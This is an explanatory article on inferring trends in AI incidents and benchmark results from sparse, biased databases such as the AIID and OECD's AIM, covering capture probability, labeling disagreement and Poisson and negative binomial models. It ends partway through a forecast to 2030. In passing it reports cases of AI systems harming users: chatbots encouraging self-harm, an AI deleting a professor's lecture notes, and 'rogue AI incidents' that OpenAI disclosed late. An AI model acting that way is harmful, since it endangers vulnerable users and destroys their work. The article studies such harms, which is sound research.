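# Estimating AI capability and incident trends from sparse, biased reporting

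## What the public records contain and what a trend in them means

There is no complete record of the harm AI systems do or of what they can do. The public records are a few incident databases, compiled mostly from news stories, and benchmark tables, which list AI models' scores on standard sets of questions or tasks. Journalists, regulators and researchers infer trends from both. A trend may reflect a change in the world or only a change in what people noticed and wrote down, and telling the two apart is a statistical problem.

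An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, as defined by the database that records it. A *report* is a single news article or other document about an incident, and one incident may have many reports.

### Who enters the cases, and what counts as one

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and opened in 2020. McGregor (2026) told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that anyone can submit a report and human reviewers check it. McGregor's title, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, gives the number of reports at the time. According to the AIID, some of the earliest cases came from the first three pages of Google results.

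*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' working rules. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a meaningful causal role. To judge the system's role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A near harm is one averted by luck or outside help. A voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops at the last moment qualifies, while a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. The editors record allegations but do not rule on them. Each incident gets one ID, and editors file a second newspaper's story, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response under that ID as a further report.

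The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which software fills automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news-tracking service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into events. AIM takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly follow) and unrelated events. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. The software compares the new event's summary with the ten most similar summaries already in AIM, and a model checks whether they describe the same incident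 or hazard.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) collects articles for four days after an event. The OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as a separate event, so AIM can count a lawsuit filed a year after an accident as a second incident, while the AIID would count both as one. AIM also includes a wide range of events. In November 2026, it listed as incidents the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs and Anthropic's Claude deleting a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. It listed Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-center parts as a hazard.

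Like the AIID, a third record, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), relies on people to submit and review its cases. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, pooled the AIID and AIAAIC and found 499 incidents involving generative AI. They excluded AIM because it is curated automatically and defines incidents more broadly. They also point out that the AIID and AIAAIC both treat an incident as a single event, so harm that builds up over years without a trigger seldom enters either database.

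Careful editors cannot always tell how many incidents a story contains. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The harm had no clear start or end date, and an editor could record it as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

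### The totals and their dates

The most convenient annual series is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 percent. Before 2022, the annual figure was always under 100.

Every such number has a *data vintage*, the date on which someone copied the database. Later copies often contain more past incidents, because editors keep adding old cases. In January 2026, Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* covered an analysis that put the 2025 total at 346. By the time the AI Index came out in April, the 2025 total was 362. It will probably keep growing.

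Newer figures exist for a different quantity, the number of cases the editors enter. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, gave the range of IDs created from August to October 2025, and Atherton (2026) continued the series in February, May and August. The range for February to April below is inferred from the ranges before and after it. The last row uses the highest ID on the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, when its latest report was dated September 19.

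| Period of entry | Incident IDs | New IDs |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| August 1–September 19, 2026 | 1619–1697 | 79 |

The apparent acceleration from 109 to 148 IDs, a pace that continued with 79 IDs in the following seven weeks, is partly a result of how Atherton searched. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, equal to more than a third of the increase, and were added because Atherton decided to search the local press and work backward. Other new IDs concern old events, such as number 1690, a police stalking case in Kansas that made the news in 2022. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

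AIM records far more incidents than the AIID, nearly as many in a month as the AIID does in a year. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326, from a query that ran to February 2 and excluded hazards. AIM's more recent totals combine incidents and hazards from all years. The total was about 17,048 in an OECD copy that included an entry dated September 16, 2026, and about 18,935 when the newest entries were dated November 10, an increase of about 34 entries a day. Some of that increase may not come from new events, because the OECD has also been relabeling entries from before November 2024, when it changed its method, and this may add or remove old cases.

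Both databases show a sharp increase, and Stanford HAI treats this agreement as some evidence that the trend is real. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both databases depend on the press, and a surge of press interest in AI would raise both counts.

### Three factors in every count

What a count can mean becomes clearer once it is written as a product:

expected recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × capture probability

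*Exposure* is the amount of use in which a harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. *Capture probability* is the chance that a harmful event ends up in the database. Suppose people hold a billion conversations with a chatbot in a year and one in a million does harm, for a total of 1,000 harmful events. If the capture probability is 2 percent, the database will contain about 20 of them.

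Incidents can go missing from the public record at several stages, and each stage needs separate treatment. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton of the AIID says that journalists cover only some events, that only some of the coverage reaches the database, and that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. Sometimes even the developer learns of an incident late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical until months after they happened.

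The product applies to each kind of harm separately, and a database's total is the sum across all kinds. If a database splits one event into several entries, as AIM can, the third factor becomes the average number of entries per event.

At least three explanations fit the AIID's 55 percent rise, from 233 to 362, equally well. Exposure may have risen by 55 percent while the harm rate per use stayed the same. Exposure could also have doubled while the harm rate fell by 22 percent, which would mean AI became safer. Or exposure may have doubled while the harm rate halved and capture rose from 2 percent to 3.1 percent.

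A longer series does not help separate the three factors, because each period adds one total and three unknowns. The AI Index series runs from 2012 to 2025, which gives 14 totals and 42 unknowns. Daily counts for one year would give 365 totals and 1,095 unknowns. Given any set of values that fits the data, doubling the exposure in every period and halving the capture probability fits equally well. Statisticians say that the factors are *not identified*, meaning that no amount of count data can separate them. A count series tracks one factor only if the other two are measured separately or assumed constant.

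Exposure is measured in some areas. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, where miles traveled measure exposure. More cars on the road push up the number of crashes even as each mile gets safer, and with mileage data one can see both trends.

Where no such measure exists, people use substitutes. The OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they seem to get more attention. Using this share removes some of the effect of growing press interest. But AI news also grows because of product launches, stock prices and elections, so the share can fall while harm per use stays flat or rises. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* has stronger support when it uses AIM as a record of how coverage shifts among 14 themes.

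### Random error and selection bias

*Random error* and *selection bias* can both distort an estimated trend. Random error is chance variation, which has a larger effect when there are few observations. Selection bias arises when recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones. It distorts a trend over time when the probability that a case is recorded changes between the periods compared.

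Suppose the same number of harmful events occurs in two successive years, so the true ratio is 1, but the share of events that get recorded rises from 2 percent to 3 percent because newspapers become more interested in them. An analyst unaware of this change computes the ratio of recorded incidents, with a 95 percent confidence interval. The usual approximation treats the counts as *Poisson*, meaning that incidents arrive independently at a steady average rate. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is then √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts.

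| True events each year | Recorded, year 1 and year 2 | Estimated ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 and 30 | 1.5 | 0.85 to 2.64 |
| 10,000 | 200 and 300 | 1.5 | 1.25 to 1.79 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 and 3,000 | 1.5 | 1.42 to 1.59 |

Suppose biased reporting makes something appear to rise when it has not. With 50 records, the interval around the estimated change is wide enough to contain the true value. With 500, the interval excludes the true value, and with 5,000, the analyst can confidently report a rise of 42 to 59 percent that did not happen. Increasing the number of records a hundredfold cuts the random error by a factor of ten but does not reduce the bias.

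Applying the same formula to the AIID's counts of 233 and 362 gives a rise of between 32 and 83 percent. Real incident counts vary more than the Poisson model allows, so an accurate interval would be wider, but chance alone is still a poor explanation for the increase. The interval describes growth in recorded incidents and does not show whether the share of incidents that get recorded changed.

Undercounting does not by itself distort a trend. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the AIID series, warns that incidents are likely undercounted, especially where there is little media coverage. That is surely right, so 362 can't be read as the number of harmful events in 2025. But a database that recorded a steady 1 percent of every kind of harm would still show the correct percentage change from year to year, give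 or take random error. The trend becomes distorted when that share changes, or when harms that the press likes to cover grow faster than harms it ignores.

### The counterpart for capabilities

A benchmark table captures a score only if someone ran the test and published the result. The probability of capture is therefore the probability that the test was run times the probability that the result was published, given that the test was run. The probability of publication may well depend on the score.

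Stanford HAI's tables show that the developers of seven prominent models, most of them from late 2025, reported capability results much more often than safety results. They reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine general capability benchmarks, and five of 63 on nine benchmarks of safety and responsible behavior. The report adds that developers run internal safety evaluations but rarely disclose them in comparable form, so a missing result can mean either that the developer didn't publish it or that nobody ran the test.

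Suppose ten models score 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, with an average of 50. One year, all the developers publish their scores. The next year the models are no better, but the developers of those scoring below 40 don't publish, so the average published score is 70. Having a thousand models spread over the same range would only make the estimate of this false 20-point gain more precise. Statistical methods that put scores from different benchmarks on one scale can work well even when many scores are missing, provided that whether a score is missing does not depend on its value in a way the method ignores.

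Missing benchmark results are easier to count than unreported incidents. A table of models against tests has an empty cell for each missing result, whereas an incident database has no row for an event that nobody reported.

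## How harmful events are filtered before they reach a database

An event must pass a series of filters before it becomes a database entry. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six. The table shows what each one requires, with invented pass rates for fatal robotaxi crashes and for loan refusals by a credit-scoring model that penalizes people from certain postcodes.

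| Filter | What has to happen | Fatal robotaxi crash | Unfair loan refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | 100% | 30% |
| Attribution | Someone recognizes AI as a cause | 95% | 20% |
| Recording | Someone writes the event down and the record survives | 100% | 50% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 100% | 10% |
| Intake | The database picks up the report | 90% | 10% |
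| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 100% | 80% |
| All six | | about 86% | 0.024% |

Each filter's pass rate applies only to events that passed the earlier filters, so multiplying the six rates gives the capture probability. (Mengesha and colleagues use "capture" for the intake filter alone.) Suppose there are 10 fatal robotaxi crashes and 10,000 unfair refusals by the lender. The database would then hold eight or nine entries about the crashes and two about the refusals. Even moderate losses compound. If every filter lets through 70 percent of events, about 12 percent reach the database, and at 50 percent each, fewer than 2 percent do.

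A fatal crash easily reaches a database because other institutions document it. Police attend, and someone has to certify the death. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has also required certain companies to report crashes that meet set criteria if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Harm caused by a lender's model, an example drawn from Mengesha and colleagues, has a low chance of inclusion. The lender operates in a country where English is not the main language, no victim can afford to bring a claim, and no journalist writes about it. Eventually the lender replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern of harm.

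Harm that happens in private can go unseen even when it is sudden and severe. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in about 4 million conversations with US users in 2025, a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm or failed to discourage them. Their search of the AIID found 12 matching entries for that year. The estimate extends OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even half the estimate would far exceed the number of entries. Usually only the user and the company can see such a conversation, and it tends to become news only after a death or a lawsuit.

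Companies seldom publish what they know about harmful events. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 recorded incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents in those filings, or 1.7 percent. That figure excludes blog posts and press statements, but official responses of any kind seem to be rare. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 163 reports that AIID editors had tagged as responses from developers or deployers, and found that 97 percent did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many described the reactions of victims or legislators, or quoted a company answering a journalist's questions.

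### Whose harms the databases contain

Richards and colleagues write that only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media reach the AIID, almost all of them through articles in English, but they give no count for either claim. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted the AIID's sources using data from May 2024. The Guardian had the most reports (143), followed by The Verge (95) and The New York Times (94), and every other outlet near the top also publishes in English.

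The AIID had no field for country at the time, so Agarwal and Nene used the AIAAIC repository, which has one. The United States accounted for 424 of its 905 incidents, or 47 percent. India, with about four times the population, accounted for 21. Differences in AI use may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it, given where the stories come from.

Well-known companies also take up much of the record. Richards and colleagues found that at least one of 16 large technology firms was a developer or deployer in 35 percent of the AIID's 962 incidents. Tesla crashes alone made up 41 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues report that Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76 percent of the 1,901 incidents they could match to securities filings, a sample that leaves out private companies such as OpenAI. Those five companies' incidents make up about 16 percent of the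 9,001 the researchers collected from three databases.

A company with billions of users has more chances to cause harm, so a concentration of incidents around it does not prove bias. A cluster is stronger evidence of bias when it can be traced to the people who submitted it. Seven AIID incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that this cluster reflects who edits the database, because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

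Very few people make most of the submissions to the AIID. Forecasters who used the database have stated, without giving counts, that one person compiled half of its reports. Agarwal and Nene found that in May 2024 Daniel Atherton had submitted 149 of the 657 incidents, or 23 percent, and four named people together had submitted about half. The forecasters may still be right, because one person could have a larger share of reports than of incidents, or could have gained a larger share since then. By 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, and the rest were anonymous. Most contributors find incidents by chance, when they read an article and then send it in.

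Because so few people process the reports, a change in one person's workload can look like a change in the number of incidents. The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes this to a limitation in data collection, not a true decline in incidents. The analysis, which business students wrote for the AIID's own blog, does not say what the limitation was. Staffing may have been the cause, since other posts on the blog show that the organization behind the database was advertising for its founding staff in March 2022 and held its first all-hands meeting that July. This evidence is circumstantial, but anyone who read the drop in reports as a drop in incidents would conclude that AI became safer in 2022 and then suddenly more dangerous in 2023.

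The choice of database matters as much as the choice of year. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,331 incidents involving children, selected from three databases using the same criteria: 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. A study of harm to children based on the AIID alone could have missed up to about 96 percent of these cases. The share may be lower because the researchers removed duplicates, so some cases counted under AIM or AIAAIC may also be in the AIID.

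### Errors after an event gets in

Some errors arise after an event has passed all six filters, and they can raise a count as well as lower it. For example, AIM's four-day collection window can turn a later lawsuit into a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched a download limited to US incidents for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, nearly a tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, a ratio of three with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.3 to 29 under the Poisson approximation. Entries per distinct case rose from eight to about 26, presumably because the subject had become a major story with lawsuits to cover.

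Across all of AIM, the effect is smaller but still large. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents in AIM in the first half of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues started from a copy of the database made in September. They checked each entry for actual harm, merged repeats, and combined any entry that matched an AIID or AIAAIC incident with that incident. That left 6,129 incidents found only in AIM.

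A *composite story* is an article about many victims at once, and it gets too little weight when an analyst counts database entries. Entry 1037 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) covers a year in which Microsoft reportedly blocked 1.6 million automated sign-ups an hour and stopped $4 billion of attempted fraud, yet it counts the same as an entry about a single scam phone call. Counting victims instead can give a composite story far too much weight. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the number of harmful cases in each AIID entry about chatbots and self-harm, and the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two composite stories accounted for nearly all of that increase. One reported OpenAI's figures on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other assessed harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

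Definitions of an AI incident differ between databases and change over time. Wei and Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) that no consensus had emerged by July 2025. Agarwal and Nene looked at six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and judged that three, including one about OpenAI using YouTube videos to train GPT-4, might not count as incidents under another definition.

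The AIID's editors changed their scheme in December 2022 by proposing a category of *variants*, which Paeth and colleagues define as events with the same causes, similar harm and the same AI system as a known incident. This makes sense for chatbots that make the same mistake with thousands of people. But if editors apply it consistently, a failure that spreads from ten users to ten thousand adds nothing to the incident count.

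### Disagreement about what kind of harm it was

Most questions about trends concern a type of harm or a level of severity, so someone has to label each incident. Researchers usually measure agreement between labelers with Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. On both scales, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of the language models that label AIID incidents for its public charts. Two experts first labeled ten incidents independently to measure how well people agree. The table lists their scores alongside those from other projects.

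| Source | What the raters judged | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Severity of harm | Two experts | 0.31 |
| MIT | Risk level under the EU's AI Act | Two experts | 0.56 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether an incident is an injury involving an autonomous vehicle | People with each other | 0.56 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | The same | Language model with people | 0.69 |
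| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm to a child | Two researchers | 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of failure behind the harm | Two researchers | 0.67 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Type of risk, who suffered and which company was involved | Language model with one person | 0.92 |

By a common convention, firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings about types of failure provisional. Severity has the weakest score in the table, which is a problem because many readers care most about whether serious incidents are increasing. MIT's sample was tiny, though, and a larger one could give a different figure.

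Language models do not look clearly worse than people at this labeling. The model that Mengesha and colleagues tested agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other, but there were only three or four raters per topic, so the difference is weak evidence. Performance depends heavily on the choice of model and the wording of its instructions. Four of the eight models that MIT tested did worse than chance on the EU risk level. After MIT rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the experts on every kind of label, but this was on the same ten incidents that had guided the rewriting. It also gave the same answer on repeated runs 94 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. MIT plans to relabel the entire database with its new setup, which is the right approach because labeling only the new incidents that way would put an artificial break in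 every series.

Labeling errors distort trends even when the error rate stays constant. Suppose a database has 2,000 incidents in each of two years, and the number involving fraud doubles from 100 to 200. The labeler recognizes 90 percent of the fraud cases and mislabels 5 percent of the other incidents as fraud. It therefore labels 185 incidents as fraud in the first year (90 correctly and 95 wrongly) and 270 in the second (180 correctly and 90 wrongly). The true increase of 100 percent appears as 46 percent because the number of false cases hardly changes, and this distortion is greater for rarer categories.

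### What a change in capture does to growth

A steady capture probability, by contrast, leaves a growth rate intact. If harmful events rise from 1,000 to 1,200 while capture stays at 10 percent, the count goes from 100 to 120. If capture rises from 10 to 15 percent, the count goes from 100 to 180. In general,

recorded growth ratio = true growth ratio × ratio of capture probabilities

which here is 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. Most of the apparent 80 percent increase comes from better recording.

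Because the pass rates of the six filters multiply, a small improvement in each is enough to raise overall capture from 10 to 15 percent. If every filter lets through 73 percent of events instead of 68 percent, overall capture rises by half. A slightly larger improvement would account for the AIID's entire 55 percent increase between 2024 and 2025. Nobody would notice a shift of five percentage points in how often victims recognize AI as a cause or how often an editor comes across an article.

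The overall capture probability can also change when the filters stay the same but the mix of events changes. Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen every year, and a database captures 40 percent of the sudden, dramatic ones and 1 percent of the slow ones. In a year with 100 dramatic events and 900 slow ones, it records 49. If the next year has 200 dramatic and 800 slow, it records 88. The count rises by 80 percent although the total number of harmful events is the same.

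MIT finds that the share of recorded AI incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating video, voices or images are now involved in around half of recorded incidents. MIT cautions that these patterns are only indicative, because reporting is voluntary and the sample is biased.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals because stable biases cancel when one period is compared with another. This is mathematically correct if the biases are stable, but there are at least three reasons to doubt that they have been.

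People are getting used to AI harm, which can change how likely an incident is to reach a database. A fraud victim who has heard of voice cloning is more likely to suspect it, so the fraud is more likely to be attributed to AI. Awareness has spread quickly, at least among companies. Allmendinger and colleagues cite figures showing that 12 percent of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in their annual reports in 2023, and 72 percent did in 2025. Familiarity can also reduce coverage, because journalists prefer new stories. Chen and colleagues found that robot accidents were among the most prominent subjects in the AIID's reports from 2015 to 2018 and that coverage then fell sharply, which they interpret as a shift in journalists' focus. The share of incidents recorded may therefore be rising for some harms and falling for others.

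New reporting laws are a second possible cause, but they have probably had little effect on public counts so far. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities, which have no duty to pool or publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of developers and the most serious events, also without public disclosure. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with an AI-specific reporting requirement as of May 2026, and they do not expect these laws to add much public data. If a regulator started publishing its reports, database counts would jump on that date, whether or not harm had increased.

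The strongest evidence is for changes in the people and methods behind the databases. The AI Incident Database announced multilingual reporting on its blog in August 2022, and some contributors now use language models and translation software to search the foreign press. Khoa Lam, who had submitted 14 percent of all incidents by May 2024, co-wrote the regular incident roundups until July 2023. Atherton has written them since April 2024, and his search of the Kosovo press shows how much one editor's decision can add to a quarter's total. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, describes a tight budget and seeks sponsors from the compliance industry, who would get direct input into the database's development. New money could pay for projects such as automated pipelines, which could increase intake very quickly.

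A constant capture rate is therefore a poor assumption for a total that covers every kind of harm over several years. Researchers can use measures of media attention to correct for some of the change in capture, and can sometimes use independent lists of events to put bounds on how many went unreported. The assumption is safer for one type of harm in one country over a short period, with the same editors searching in the same way. It is safest where the capture rate is already high, because the rate has little room to rise. Under the invented rates, perfect reporting would increase the count of fatal robotaxi crashes by only 17 percent. Better reporting alone could increase the count of loan refusals tenfold, and the database would still be missing more than 99.7 percent of all refusals.

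## Fitting and forecasting a trend in incident counts

Incident totals would vary by chance even if capture never changed, so an analyst who wants a growth rate has to fit a model to them. A straight line is a poor fit for counts because it can fall below zero. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a standard time-series method to forecast how many self-driving car incidents the AIID would record each month, and got 0.8, with a 95 percent interval from −0.9 to 2.5. They recognized the negative values as an artifact of a method that isn't built for counts. A Poisson model with the same average would put about 95 percent of months between zero and two incidents. Researchers who predict road accidents also moved from linear to Poisson models, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Emergency Response* (2023).

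### Turning a slope into yearly growth

*Poisson regression* treats the count in each period as a Poisson variable and makes the logarithm of its expected value a straight line in time:

log μₜ = a + bt

Here μₜ is the expected count in year t, a sets the starting level and b is the slope. Software finds the values of a and b that make the recorded counts most probable. Because of the logarithm (the *log link*), the expected count can never be negative, and each year multiplies it by eᵇ. A slope of 0.44 therefore means growth of about 55 percent a year, since e^0.44 is about 1.55. An analyst who can measure exposure may add its logarithm to the equation as an *offset*, and the slope then describes the trend in incidents per unit of use.

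*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) lists three AI Index totals: 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Poisson regression on these totals gives b = 0.443, an annual growth factor of 1.56, and the fitted curve passes within one incident of each total. The model has two parameters and only three data points to fit, so the close fit is weak evidence that growth is exponential. The 95 percent interval for the annual growth factor is 1.42 to 1.71, which compounds over five years to a much wider range of about 6 to 15.

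The growth rate implied by a slope depends on the slope's unit of time. Abraham and colleagues fitted a closely related model to 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 and found a slope of 0.362 per standard deviation of the time variable, which is about 37 months. The expected count therefore grew by 44 percent every 37 months. The slope per year is 0.362 × 12/37 = 0.117, or growth of 12 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 22 percent.

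The choice of date affects the trend even more than the choice of unit. The same researchers found that counts rose when grouped by the date of the incident but declined when grouped by the date of the report. They suspect that the rise reflects greater exposure as the industry grew and greater capture as reporting improved.

They also fitted a straight line to the monthly counts and found a rise of 0.006 incidents a month. They called the trend flat, with a p-value of 0.775. A p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no trend. This one is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Over a year, the rise adds up to about 12 percent of the average monthly count, the same growth as in the count model. Given the variance they report over 128 months, the standard error should be about 0.002, which puts the slope nearly three standard errors from zero.

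### Clustered counts and empty months

In a Poisson model the variance equals the mean. Incident counts often vary more than that, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. One cause is clustering, as when a famous victim sets off a wave of stories about similar cases or an editor spends a month on one country's press. An analyst who ignores overdispersion gets intervals that are too narrow and will too often mistake a chance cluster for a trend.

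*Negative binomial regression* keeps the same equation for the expected count but lets the underlying rate vary randomly around it. The variance becomes

μ + αμ²

where α measures the extra variation. With an average of 20 incidents a month and α = 0.5, the variance is 220 instead of 20, so the standard deviation is about 15 instead of 4.5. If α is zero, the model reduces to the Poisson.

Some incident series need this correction much more than others. Abraham and colleagues found that monthly counts of self-driving car incidents had a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, and the negative binomial model fitted them hardly any better than the Poisson. Counts of the 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 varied 1.85 times as much as the Poisson model allowed, even after the researchers adjusted for the availability of deepfake software and for public interest. They attribute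 the excess variation to viral cases such as the deepfakes of Taylor Swift in January 2024.

The analyst has some discretion in choosing α. Abraham and colleagues found that 0.5 fitted the deepfake counts best, but they used 1.5 because smaller values left too little variation for the next step of their analysis, a search for break dates. At 1.5 the model assumes about twice as much variation as the data contain, so its standard errors are too large. Their test for acceleration in deepfake incidents gave a p-value of 0.055, close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that the choice of α could have determined whether the result was statistically significant.

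The self-driving car series does not need a *zero-inflated* model, even though 73 of its 128 months have no incidents. Analysts of emergency data often use these models, which assume that some periods are empty for a separate reason, such as a service that was not yet running. For the self-driving car data, a Poisson model with a mean of 0.62 already implies 69 empty months, and a negative binomial model with the observed variance implies 73.

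Zeros cause more trouble when an analyst fits an ordinary line to the logarithms of the counts. Zero has no logarithm, so the analyst has to drop the empty months or add an arbitrary constant to the counts. Dropping the empty months would raise the average here from 0.62 to 1.44 incidents a month, and if most of them came early, it would also hide growth. Poisson regression avoids the problem because it takes the logarithm of the expected count, which is always above zero.

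### The rise from 2024 to 2025

The AIID's growth ratio is 362/233 = 1.55. The logarithm of this ratio has a Poisson standard error of 0.084, which gives the 95 percent interval of 1.32 to 1.83 reported earlier.

Overdispersion cannot be estimated from two totals, so the analyst has to assume a value. If the variance is four times the mean, the standard error doubles to 0.168 and the interval becomes 1.12 to 2.16. That ratio is not extreme for a yearly total of about 300, because it corresponds to an underlying rate that varies by about 10 percent from year to year. The interval would include no growth if the variance were a little over seven times the mean, which requires the rate to vary by only about 14 percent.

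Neither interval allows for a change in capture. The table shows the effect of two such changes and of a different data vintage.

| Assumption | Growth ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson counts, constant capture | 1.55 | 1.32 to 1.83 |
| Variance four times the mean, constant capture | 1.55 | 1.12 to 2.16 |
| Poisson counts, capture rose by 20% | 1.29 | 1.10 to 1.53 |
| Poisson counts, capture fell by 20% | 1.94 | 1.65 to 2.29 |
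| Poisson counts, constant capture, 265 incidents in 2024 | 1.37 | 1.17 to 1.60 |

Researchers disagree even about whether capture has risen or fallen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI risks, suggests that fading coverage of routine failures lowers capture far more than growing public attention raises it. If so, harm rose faster than the count. *The Watchtower Imperative* interprets the rising count as a sign that safety assurance is falling behind deployment, but that conclusion needs information on both capture and exposure.

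The last row uses a count from The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025), which put the AIID's total for 2024 at 265 on July 2, 2025. The AI Index still used 233 in April 2026. Unless the two counted differently, the 233 comes from an earlier copy of the database. The row's ratio of 1.37 is probably too low, because the 265 includes six months of late additions, whereas the 362 for 2025 dates from early 2026. Counts taken equally long after each year ended would probably give a ratio closer to 1.55.

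### Choosing a break date

A trend can also change partway through a series. Analysts often model this with a *hinge*, an extra term that lets the slope change at a chosen date. A standard test for a change in slope is valid if the analyst picks the date in advance, for example because a reporting law took effect then. It is misleading if the analyst picks the date by looking for a bend in the data. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, ten independent tests will find at least one false break about 40 percent of the time. Tests at neighboring dates in one series are related, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

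Software that searches for breaks needs a rule for how many to accept. Abraham and colleagues used an algorithm called PELT, which adds a break only if the improvement in fit exceeds a penalty. On their adjusted deepfake series, a penalty of 0.5 produced eight segments. Penalties from 1 to 2.5 produced five, those from 3 to 7.5 produced three, and those from 8 to 10 produced two. They chose three segments because that result held over the widest range of penalties. But they also chose which penalties to test, and testing up to 20 would have increased the share of penalties that produced fewer than three segments.

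The date of the jump depends on the number of segments. With three segments, the level jumps in March 2022, which the researchers connect to the release of easy face-swapping tools. With five, the main jump comes in January 2023, so an explanation tied to March 2022 no longer matches its date. Both versions show low levels in the early years and a higher level from 2023, so the broad shift is better supported than its timing.

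### A forecast to 2030

Forecasting incidents is established practice in other safety fields, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still in its early stages. A team won a 2025 hackathon hosted by the AI safety organizations Apart Research and BlueDot Impact with one of the few forecasts of the AIID's totals. They predicted that recorded incidents would increase 6- to 11-fold by 2030.

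The forecast starts with a Poisson regression on yearly totals, with a hinge at 2021:

log μₜ = a + bt + c × max(0, t − 2021)

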